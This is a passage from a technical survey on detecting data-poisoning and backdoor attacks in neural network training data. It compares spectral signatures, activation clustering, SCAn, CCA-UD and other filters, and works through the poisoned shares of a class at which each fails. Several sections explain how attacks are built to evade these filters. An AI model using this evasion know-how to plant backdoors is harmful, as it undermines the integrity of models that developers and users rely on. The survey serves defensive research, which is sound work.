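The defender can then use a small trusted set to pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and they expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. When representations have thousands of coordinates, this is far fewer than the defender would need to estimate a mean by averaging clean examples, because that number grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With the 8,192 coordinates in Tamang's network, averaging takes roughly 8,000 examples to bring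 the total error down to the size of the spread along one coordinate.

Greater accuracy requires a longer list. Chen and colleagues show that to get within a distance ε of the true mean, the list needs a length of about

L = exp(C · log²(1/α) / ε²)

where C is a constant. They give an algorithm that achieves this and prove that no algorithm can do much better. The length does not depend on the number of coordinates, and about log(L)/ε² trusted examples are enough to choose from the list. The theorem assumes that the spread of the sound data is known and equal in every direction, which learned representations do not satisfy, so these figures are a guide to what is possible in principle.

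None of this works when α is zero. The limit of 2/α becomes infinite, and the consistency test only requires the density of the data to be at least zero, so every point in space is a possible mean. Trusted examples can't help, because there is no longer a short list to choose from. Charikar and colleagues likewise say that untrusted data can't reduce the amount of trusted data needed if we assume nothing about the untrusted data.

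A formula from Chaudhuri and colleagues shows what the defender should do in that case. For data confined to a ball of radius r, the best achievable squared error in estimating the mean is, up to a constant factor,

r² × the smallest value of (1/N(t) + t²)

where t is a cut-off between 0 and 1, and N(t) is the number of examples whose probability of corruption is at most t. Suppose a defender has 30 trusted birds and 4,970 birds that are certainly corrupt. Using only the trusted birds (t = 0) gives 1/30, or about 0.03. Using all 5,000 (t = 1) gives slightly more than 1. The defender should ignore the corrupt birds and treat the 30 trusted ones as the baseline.

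### Baselines from outside the class

The second premise, that the defender must estimate the baseline from the suspect class, is the easiest to challenge. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured how much the source of the baseline matters. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and removed training points that lay too far from the centre of their class. When the filter used the true centres, which a real defender would not know, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data.

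In the other version, the filter computed the centres from the poisoned data, and an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%. The poisoned points pulled the estimated centre towards themselves, which tilted the filter's accepted region and let in points that the true centres would have excluded. The poisoned points made up only about 23% of the final dataset, so a baseline built on ordinary averages can fail even when clean examples are still a large majority.

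A correct baseline does not guarantee safety either. On a set of film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true centre of each class. Because so many of the words were irrelevant, an attacker could add damaging points that stayed close to the centre.

Other classes in the same dataset can also provide a baseline. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that most methods for finding a backdoor in a trained model look for one class whose statistics are extreme compared with the rest. A whole-class attack doesn't remove this baseline, because the other classes are still clean. But the defender must assume that clean classes resemble each other in whatever the detector measures. The paper also notes that a class's statistic depends on its ordinary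 features as well as any trigger, so natural differences between classes can hide a weak backdoor.

A detector that compares classes instead of examples needs most classes to be clean. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, flags a class when its score is far from the median over all classes. If an attacker adds class-wise noise to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, as Huang and colleagues did, the median class is corrupt too.

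Yang and colleagues also use 30 trusted images per class. Their detector reconstructs each suspect representation as a weighted average of trusted ones from the same class, then looks for a leftover difference that many examples share. The invariance proof does not apply to this detector, because an attack that shifts the whole class does not move the trusted images. In the clean-label tests, at most 50% of the target class was corrupt. In the relabelling tests, moving 5% of CIFAR-100 into one class put 2,500 corrupt images beside 500 sound ones, so about 83% of the class was corrupt. The detector still found at least 99.4% of the corrupt images in all three attacks at that rate. Yang and colleagues did not test a class with no sound images.

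Outside knowledge can replace trusted examples. Davies and Gather note that if we know the range in which the true value must lie, we can build an estimator with a breakdown point of 1 by never letting the estimate leave that range. Someone who knows that the object in the measurement example is less than 10 units long would reject all five wrong values. But a high breakdown point doesn't make an estimator accurate. Davies and Gather mention an estimator of life expectancy that no attacker can move because it always answers 75, whatever the data.

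Some detectors avoid the first premise because they don't measure distance between examples. For example, one may track how quickly the model learns each example, but it still needs some idea of the normal speed for comparison.

The fourth premise, that no sound examples remain, treats each example as either sound or corrupt. But a photograph of a bird with one altered pixel is still mostly sound. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a newer branch of statistics for finding individual wrong values inside otherwise good records. A defender could try this by comparing the images of a class one pixel position at a time. This would not help against the one-pixel attack, because the altered pixel is in the same place in every image, so the baseline for that position contains no sound values. Charikar and colleagues mention a related limitation of a popular method, which tolerates many wrong entries in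 a table of data only if they are spread evenly enough.

If an attacker put the mark at a different random position in each image, every image would be corrupt, but at any given position most images would keep their original value. In principle, those values would restore a usable baseline for the detector. However, ordinary photographs vary so much at each position that a single altered pixel might still not stand out.

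## Detectors that look for unusual examples

Most of the best-known methods for finding unusual training examples date from 2017 to 2023. Some measure distances between inputs, and others use learned representations. They take their baselines from the suspect class, a trusted set or a mixture of the two. Their designers mostly tested them on classes where most examples were clean, and none of the tests described here used a class with no clean examples.

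### Distance between inputs

The filter that Steinhardt and colleagues tried on handwritten 1s and 7s combines two rules. For an input x with label y, let μ be the centre of its class and μ′ the centre of the other class. The "sphere" rule keeps x only if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

so it removes anything too far from the class centre in any direction. The "slab" rule keeps x only if

|(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s

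which measures distance only along the line between the two centres. A digit that moves along this line looks more like the other digit, so the slab rule ignores variation that has little to do with telling the classes apart. The defender chooses the limits r and s, for example so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack, including attacks nobody has tried. Their calculation assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that the filter does not change the clean data much. When the filter used the true class centres, the upper limit on test error was 7% for the digits and 10% for dog and fish photographs. When it used centres estimated from the poisoned data, they could still guarantee a good result if the poisoned points amounted to at most 5% of the clean data. When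 they amounted to 30%, an attack raised the error on the dog and fish photographs from 1% to 22%.

The equally large attack on the digits also got past this filter, and it put almost all its poisoned points in one place. The dataset has about 6,500 digits per class, so if all 3,900 poisoned points had the same label, they made up only about 38% of that class.

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) took the baseline from trusted examples instead. The defender divides the trusted examples by class and gives each example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The defender then sets a cut-off for each class, for example the score that 99% of its trusted examples fall below, and discards any new example that scores above the cut-off for its class.

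On a set of emails, adding 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones raised a spam classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the nearest-neighbour filter, the error was 11.4% with or without the attack. A faster version, which looks for neighbours in a random sample of 20 trusted examples, kept the error at 12.0% or below. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter. Outlier detection again prevented much of the increase.

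Paudice and colleagues say their defence "works if the data used to train the outlier detector is trusted", because an attacker could otherwise poison the detector too. They expect a developer to check only a small fraction of the data by hand, but in the experiments the trusted set was as large as the clean training set. Each set had 200 emails or 800 digits.

The attacks were also easy to detect. A point far from the real data has more influence on a linear classifier, so an attacker concerned only with damage will move the poisoned points away from the real data. When Paudice and colleagues instead changed the labels of ordinary examples, the attack did less damage to an undefended classifier, but the corrupted examples were much harder for the filter to find.

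A defender can also use nearest neighbours to correct wrong labels, by giving each example the most common label among its neighbours. A spam email relabelled as legitimate is then labelled spam again. Li, Miller and colleagues point out in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2022) that this fails when there are so many poisoned examples that they are each other's neighbours. Choosing the number of neighbours well also requires clean data.

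Li and colleagues propose a method that needs no trusted set. It models each class as a mixture of several groups and checks whether removing a group, or moving its examples to other classes, gives a better description of the whole dataset. The measure is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k × (number of parameters) − L

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, and k is a fixed cost per parameter. A lower BIC is better. If an attacker relabels some birds as frogs, those birds fit the model of the bird class better than that of the frog class, so moving them back lowers the BIC. The other classes therefore serve as part of the baseline. But after a complete swap of the bird and frog labels, no move would improve the fit.

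### Why a small share is not enough

Attackers who plan for these filters can get past them with only a little poisoned data. On linear classifiers, attacks that added only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. These attacks got past filters based on distance to the class centre, the slab rule, nearest neighbours, training loss, and distance from a low-dimensional space fitted to the data. Attacks designed without regard to the filters failed against them.

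The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to defeat. If it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, six poisoned points placed close together all get low scores, however far they are from the rest of the class. Placing the points close together also helps them evade a filter based on training loss. Fitting a hundred similar examples reduces the total loss more than fitting one odd example does, so the model tends to fit the group, and the loss on each of its examples is then low.

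This crowding doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. When the model is a common two-class linear classifier and the filter's accepted region has no gaps or dents, an attacker can get the same result with copies of just one point per class. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

Filters based on a class centre are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data cannot move the centre far without going outside the accepted region. The attacker instead searches inside that region for the points that do the most damage. One fast method is to pick a faulty model that makes many errors on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, then look for points in the region that will lead training to that model.

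About 30% of the roughly 4,100 emails in the Enron training set are spam. Even if all the poisoned emails had been labelled spam, they would have made up only about 9% of the spam class. The attacker in these experiments had many advantages, including knowledge of the clean data and the defence. The experiments also tested attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoor mark may change only a few pixels, so the distance between two images is of little use for finding it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* looks for the mark in learned representations instead, because a network that relies on the mark should amplify it there. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes representations from one of its later layers and scores each example by its squared distance from the class mean along the direction of greatest variation. They then remove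 the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

The algorithm removes 1.5ε examples from every class, where ε is the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. It does this for every class because the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. If an attacker adds 500 images to one class of CIFAR-10 and the defender sets ε to 500, the algorithm removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of these 7,500 images are clean. The algorithm would remove just as many from a dataset without any poison, so the defender cannot learn from it whether an attack took place.

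The method has a mathematical guarantee, in which ε stands for the poisoned share of the class and must be below 1/2. Let μ_D be the mean of the clean representations, μ_W the mean of the poisoned ones, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a cut-off with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

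The reason lies in the covariance matrix of the class, which is

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the two groups and Δ is the difference between their means. The first two terms describe the variation within the groups. The third adds variation along the line between the two means. If the gap is large enough, this extra variation outweighs the rest, so the direction of greatest variation lies close to that line, and the score picks up the difference between the groups. The third term disappears when ε is 0 or 1, because a class with only one group has no gap.

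By this standard, a larger attack is easier to detect as long as the poisoned share is below one half, because the required gap between the two means shrinks as that share grows. The means must be about 11σ apart when the share is 5%, 7.7σ at 10%, and 3.9σ at 40%.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class, each marked with a single pixel or a small X or L. These images made up 4.8% or 9.1% of the enlarged class. The table gives results for six of the attacks. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data makes the same error.

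| Attacker's label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog | 500 | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
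| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The method missed the most marked images where the attack had worked least well. This makes sense because a network that has only partly learned a mark will separate the marked images less clearly. The few it missed were not enough to restore the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93% despite the loss of so much clean data.

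The same calculation on raw pixels did not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The lengths of the representation vectors overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images, so a simpler score based on length would not have been enough either.

The researchers say the method "crucially relies" on clean and poisoned representations differing much more than clean ones differ among themselves. To test this, they merged the cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied. The method still removed every poisoned car image from that class. But cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a car, so a harder test is possible.

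SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the method against attacks that leave a weaker signal. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with robust statistics, then rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary about equally in every direction. A small poisoned group that natural variation would have hidden then stands out. The robust estimates still require most of the class to be clean. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), Guo, Tondi and Barni point out that both methods also assume the defender knows an upper limit on the share of poisoned examples.

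### Activation clustering

Spectral signatures give each example a score, whereas activation clustering divides a class into groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, if stop signs with stickers are mislabelled as speed-limit signs in the training data, the network learns to recognise them by their stop-sign features and the sticker, rather than by the features of real speed-limit signs. This difference should be visible in the network's last hidden layer.

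The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the activations for each class and compresses them to ten numbers per example. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one and moves each centre to the mean of its examples, repeating the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It always produces two clusters, even from a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three tests for deciding this.

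The simplest test compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes often split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split into clusters of 15% and 85%. A defender who believes that an attacker can corrupt at most p% of a class can flag any cluster that holds less than p% of it. However, two clean digit classes split 30/70, and a warning-sign class with 30% poison split 29/71. At 30% poison, cluster sizes alone can't distinguish a poisoned class from a clean one, even though most of the poisoned class is still clean.

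Another test uses the silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that the class contains two distinct groups. Chen and colleagues then treat the smaller group as poisoned, "assuming that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data". They suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, but would prefer to set it using trusted data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones scored at least 0.13, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

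The most reliable test retrains the network without the suspicious cluster and uses the new network to classify the removed examples. Suppose the new network gives l of them their existing label and p of them the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The new network usually assigns poisoned examples to their original class, so the defender can also tell which class they came from.

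This third test does not require the poisoned cluster to be the smaller one, but it assumes that the poisoned examples are mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the marked bird images are correctly labelled, so a network trained on the other bird images will probably classify them as birds, and the cluster passes the test. If a clean-label attack marks the whole class, both clusters consist of marked birds, and a network trained on one is even more likely to give the other the same label.

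Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class. On MNIST at 10%, the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters based on raw pixels. Clustering separated clean from poisoned examples perfectly on traffic signs and on film reviews poisoned with the invented signature "travelerthehorse". Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class barely affected the results, even when the poison came from three other digits.

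Activation clustering did less well in later tests. Guo and colleagues ran it on MNIST, with poisoned images that were relabelled and given a mark of 3 × 3 pixels. The AUROC was 0.997 when 18.6% of the class was corrupted, but 0.757 at 9.6% and 0.563 at 2.5%. They attribute the decline to k-means, which works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size. However, Chen and colleagues found nearly perfect clusters at 10% on the same dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the result at 9.6%. The method's performance may therefore depend heavily on the network and other details of the set-up.

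Guo and colleagues also had trouble choosing a cut-off for cluster size. With 35.9% of the class corrupted, the AUROC was 0.998, but the detector found no poisoned images at the cut-off they had set using clean data, because the poisoned cluster was too large for the detector to flag. A high AUROC shows that a good cut-off exists, but the defender has to find it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

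### Separating what an image shows from how it varies

An attacker can also make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, did this with an attack on German traffic signs. They added the mark to signs from one class and gave them the attacker's label, as usual, but they also added the mark to signs from other classes and kept their correct labels. The network therefore had to learn that the mark changes the label only for signs from the first class, and the representations of the poisoned signs moved closer to those of clean signs in the target class.

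Activation clustering performed poorly against this attack. It flagged 77.5% of the clean classes at a cut-off that caught 95% of the attacked ones, whereas it had flagged no clean classes against an ordinary backdoor. The attack needed mislabelled images equal to only 2% of the dataset and correctly labelled marked images equal to a further 1%.

To detect such attacks, Tang and colleagues developed SCAn, which treats a representation r as the sum of two parts:

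r = μ + e

Here μ is the identity of the class, such as a particular person's face, and e is the variation between images, such as lighting, pose or expression. The method assumes that every representation splits this way, and that the variation follows the same distribution in every clean class. For example, people smile in much the same way, so a defender can learn from one set of faces how a smile changes the representation and apply this to another set.

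The defender first estimates the covariance matrix S of the variation from a trusted set. For each suspect class, SCAn then compares two models. One has a single identity μ, and the other has two identities, μ₁ and μ₂, with each image assigned to one of them. The improvement from using two is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

where the sum runs over all images in the class and μⱼ is the identity assigned to each image. A large J means that the class is much easier to describe as a mixture of two groups. SCAn flags a class when its J is far above the median for all classes.

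At the cut-off that caught 95% of the attacked classes, SCAn flagged only 0.15% of the clean classes in the traffic-sign dataset and none in CIFAR-10. The main experiments used a trusted set equal to 10% of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough on traffic signs. SCAn also worked when up to 17% of the images in the trusted set were corrupt. With a trusted set equal to 1% of the dataset, it missed some attacked classes when the attacker targeted eight or more at once. More trusted data fixed this as long as the attacker targeted fewer than half of the classes.

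Tang and colleagues give the size of their attacks as a share of the whole dataset rather than of the target class. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 mislabelled images, about 17% of the enlarged class. On traffic signs, they used 800, which would be about 46% of an average-sized class and more than half of a small one. Such a large share does not necessarily prevent SCAn from flagging the class, since the test only checks whether the class contains two groups. Deciding which group is poisoned is harder. Guo and colleagues treated the smaller group as the poisoned one and found that SCAn ranked the MNIST images almost exactly backwards when 55% of the class was corrupt.

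A class made up entirely of marked birds may form only one group. J, which measures how much better two groups fit the class than one, would then be small, and SCAn would probably not flag the class.

### Testing what a cluster does to the network

Guo and colleagues designed their detector, CCA-UD, to work whether the poisoned examples are few or many. They replaced k-means with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by density. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a set radius, and core points within that radius of each other join the same cluster. The clusters can differ greatly in size, and the defender doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.

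Cluster size plays no part in the next step. For each cluster, the defender calculates

β = (mean of the cluster) − (mean of trusted examples of the same class)

β should be small if the cluster is clean, but if the cluster carries a mark, β should contain whatever the mark adds to the representation. The defender then adds β to the representations of trusted examples from all other classes and lets the network finish classifying them. If the network assigns at least a chosen share of these examples to the suspect class, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

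This test also covers clean-label attacks, because it looks for the effect of the mark instead of a wrong label. Guo and colleagues set the cut-off so that the detector would flag about 5% of trusted examples. On MNIST, averaged over contamination shares up to 55%, it found 96.6% to 98.3% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean images in the same class. On traffic signs, it found 96.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean ones. It performed worst when very little of the class was poisoned, with an AUROC of 0.949 on MNIST at 2.5% contamination.

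The same experiments included two other detectors that don't treat the larger group as clean. One of them, Cluster Impurity, blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network's predictions change, assuming that blurring destroys the mark. On MNIST it had an average AUROC of 0.964 against the small square mark on relabelled images, but only 0.178 against a smooth brightness gradient, which blurring doesn't remove. It also failed against clean-label attacks, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled and the network still predicts the same class after blurring.

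Beatrix compares products of activations with those of trusted examples. It did well on MNIST, but its average AUROC was only 0.519 on photographs of clothing, where each representation had 9,216 numbers. CCA-UD reached 0.997 on the same task. So even a detector with trusted data must measure something that the mark changes.

In principle, CCA-UD could flag a wholly corrupt class, because the trusted mean doesn't come from the corrupt examples. If every bird in the training set carries a mark and the trusted birds do not, β should still contain the effect of the mark. But Guo and colleagues did not test this. They also counted only attacks that succeeded at least 90% of the time and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. This would exclude many whole-class attacks on a ten-class dataset, because failing on one class lowers overall accuracy by far more than one point.

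### Baselines and tested shares

The next table compares the main methods and SCR, the 2026 detector that reconstructs suspect representations from trusted ones. The last column gives the corrupted share of the class after the attack, calculated from image counts where necessary. More recent tests include shares well above one half, but only for detectors that use trusted data.

| Method | Baseline | Trusted data | Largest class contamination share tested |
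|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab rules, with estimated centres (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Class centres in the suspect data | No | About 38%, if all the poison had one label |
| Nearest neighbours (Paudice and colleagues) | Trusted examples of the class | Yes | Not given by class; 20 poisoned per 100 clean examples overall |
| Spectral signatures | Mean and main direction of the suspect class | No | 9% |
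| Activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) | Larger cluster, or a network retrained without the suspect cluster | No | 33%; 55% in later tests |
| SCAn (Tang and colleagues) | Variation in trusted data, and the median over classes | Yes | 17% on CIFAR-10, about 46% for an average traffic sign; 55% in later tests |
| CCA-UD (Guo and colleagues) | Mean of trusted examples of the class | Yes | 55% |
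| SCR (Yang and colleagues) | 30 trusted images per class, and the median over classes | Yes | About 83% |

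## Outlier scores as the corrupted share grows: a worked calculation

Suppose a class contains a clean group and a poisoned group, and the means of their representations lie a distance Δ apart. Let ε be the class contamination share. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between the two group means, εΔ from the clean one and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. If Δ is large compared with the spread within each group, the direction of greatest variation follows this line, and the typical squared scores are

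clean: ε²Δ²

poisoned: (1 − ε)²Δ²

Both terms appear in the proof of the guarantee in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. That guarantee covers only shares below one half, but the algebra works up to 100%, so the table covers the full range. It uses Δ = 10 and bell-shaped groups with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Ordinary variation adds about 1 to each typical score.

| Class contamination share | Typical clean score | Typical poisoned score | Variance added by the gap | AUROC within the class |
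|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 10.9 | 44.9 | 22.1 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 21 | below 0.01 |
| 100% | no clean examples | 0 | 0 | undefined |

When 5% of the class is poisoned, the class mean is close to the clean group, so the poisoned examples get higher outlier scores. As the poisoned share grows, the mean moves towards the poisoned group. At 50%, it is halfway between the two groups, so both get the same scores however large Δ is. Above 50%, the clean examples are farther from the mean, and the detector flags them instead.

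An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the defender could reverse the ranking. To do that, they would first have to know that most of the class was poisoned.

### How much variance the gap adds

The gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance, which is largest when the corrupted share is 50%, the same point at which the scores stop separating the groups. There, the spectral method finds the right direction, but its scores don't distinguish one end from the other.

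Published measurements fit this formula fairly well. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* reports that adding marked planes to the bird class moved the class mean by 6.194 units. If the attacker added 500 planes to the 5,000 birds, ε is 1/11. The shift equals εΔ, so Δ is about 68, and the gap should add about 384 to the variance. Over 5,500 images, the square root of the total score is then about 1,453. The measured figure rose from 1,194 to 1,613, and ordinary variation along the same line could account for the difference between 1,453 and 1,613. For marked cars labelled as cats, the gap alone would give 1,722, and the measured figure was 1,884.

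When the share is very small, the gap may add too little variance for the method to find the right direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *SPECTRE* with a one-pixel mark on CIFAR-10. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. With about 64 to 256, the original spectral method removed clean images and left a network that was easier to attack than one trained without a defence. With 512 or more, it removed the backdoor completely.

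An attacker can also spread the added variance over several directions. The original method removed 94% of 500 poisoned images when they all had the same pixel mark. When the attacker split the poisoned images into two groups with different pixel marks, the method missed most of them, and the attack still had a 91% success rate.

The same limit applies when nearly all the examples are poisoned. Suppose the clean and poisoned examples both have a variance of 5 in some direction unrelated to the attack. With a gap of Δ = 10 between the means and a variance of 1 along the line joining them, the gap determines the direction of greatest variance only when the poisoned share is between about 4.2% and 95.8%. Above that range, the detector ranks examples by differences unrelated to the attack. At 100%, those are the only differences left, as in the earlier proof for a class that shifts as a whole.

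### What the filter removes

The spectral method removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε of the class, so it deletes the whole class once the corrupted share reaches two-thirds. This removes the poison, but the model can no longer learn the class.

When the poisoned share is just below two-thirds, the result may be worse. With 5,000 clean images and 7,500 poisoned ones, the poisoned share is 60%. The method removes 90% of the class, and the clean images have the highest scores. Almost all of the 1,250 remaining images are poisoned, so the filter has turned a partial attack into nearly a whole-class attack.

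With 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, the scores no longer distinguish the two groups. The filter removes 7,500 images, so about 1,250 poisoned ones would survive. In the original experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of at least 74%.

These examples assume that the defender knows ε. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that a real defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate, and they remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead. Removing a fixed share avoids deleting the whole class but does not correct the ranking. If 70% of a class of 10,000 images is poisoned and the defender removes the top 15%, the class loses 1,500 of its 3,000 clean images and hardly any poisoned ones. The poisoned share then rises from 70% to about 82%.

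The defender also needs to base the number of images removed on the poisoning rate within the target class rather than across the whole dataset. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) removes a fraction 1.5p of each class. If p is the poisoning rate of the whole dataset, then at p = 1% on CIFAR-10 the filter removes about 83 of the 5,500 images in the target class, although 500 of them are poisoned.

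### Activation clustering at high shares

ε(1 − ε)Δ² also determines how k-means splits the class. With two clusters, k-means tries to find the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres. Separating the clean and poisoned groups reduces that average by ε(1 − ε)Δ², while cutting one bell-shaped group in half reduces it by only about 0.64 times the variance in the direction of the cut. In the worked example, k-means should therefore separate clean from poisoned examples almost perfectly at 5%, 33%, 50% and 70%. At 100%, no clean examples remain, so it can only cut the poisoned group in half.

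But the defender still has to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, and the tests Chen and colleagues proposed for this fail at different shares of corrupted data.

The relative-size test flags a cluster if its share of the class falls below a cut-off. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), the code that Chen and colleagues released sets the cut-off at 35%. This is also the default in trojanvision's *training_filtering*, part of a software library for backdoor research. The cut-off guards against false alarms, because k-means splits clean classes too but, as Guo and colleagues note, tends to cut a uniform class into equal halves, both of which are above 35%.

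A cut-off of 35% still allows some false alarms, since it would flag the two clean digit classes that split 30/70 in the original experiments. The test also flags nothing when the poisoned share is between 35% and 65%. Above 65%, the clean group falls below the cut-off, so the test flags that group instead. At a poisoned share of 70%, a defender who deletes the flagged cluster removes every clean example in the class.

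The silhouette score does not depend on which cluster is poisoned. In the ten-dimensional worked example, it is about 0.6 at every share under 100% in the table. The score correctly indicates two groups, but the defender must still decide which one is poisoned. Defenders usually assume it is the smaller cluster, as does *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021). At 50% neither cluster is smaller, and at 70% the smaller cluster is the clean one. The trojanvision version applies the 35% cut-off after a high silhouette score, so at 50% it detects two distinct groups and flags neither.

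When 100% of the class is poisoned, the silhouette score drops to about 0.06 because k-means splits a single group in half. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the fully poisoned class would pass as clean.

Retraining without the suspect cluster can still work when 50% of the class is corrupted. Suppose an attacker marks images of trucks and labels them "frog". If the defender removes the marked images, the retrained network still has real frogs and other trucks to learn from, so it should classify most of the removed images as trucks.

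The defender has to remove the right cluster, though. If they remove the real frogs, the new network's only training examples labeled "frog" are marked trucks. It will probably classify the removed frogs as some other animal, and the test will flag them as poisoned. At 50%, the test could flag both clusters if the defender tries each in turn. At 70%, a defender who tests only the smaller cluster would discard the clean examples.

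When every example is poisoned, the test fails whichever cluster the defender removes, because the new network learns the same link between mark and label from the remaining examples.

The table summarises these predictions for a relabelling attack, assuming that k-means separates the two groups whenever both are present.

| Class contamination share | Relative size, 35% cut-off | High silhouette score, smaller cluster treated as poisoned | Retraining without the poisoned cluster |
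|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Flags poisoned examples | Flags poisoned examples | Flags poisoned examples |
| 33% | Flags poisoned examples | Flags poisoned examples | Flags poisoned examples |
| 50% | Flags nothing | Cannot choose | Flags poisoned examples |
| 70% | Flags clean examples | Flags clean examples | Flags poisoned examples |
| 100% | Flags nothing | Flags nothing | Flags nothing |

### Two detectors that failed together

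Tamang ran the spectral method and activation clustering on the same poisoned datasets. The attack added a white 3 × 3 patch to images from other classes and gave them the target label. Tamang trained a small network five times at each poisoning rate and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, both detectors worked at rates of 1% and 5% and failed at 10%.

| Poisoning rate | Class contamination share | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images that clustering caught |
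|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

Tamang used the relative-size test with the 35% guard. The poisoned cluster is just small enough to flag at a share of 33.3% but too large at 50%, where clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Tamang suggests the guard is the likely cause but did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images before the guard suppressed the result.

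On PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays, where a 10% poisoning rate meant a contamination share of only 28.0%, clustering caught 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run, with no false alarms. Both experiments used the same guard, so the contamination share probably explains the difference better than the poisoning rate does.

The guard also did not prevent false alarms in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs without poison, where clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang does not know why, but the numbers would fit a single clean class of 5,000 images splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other.

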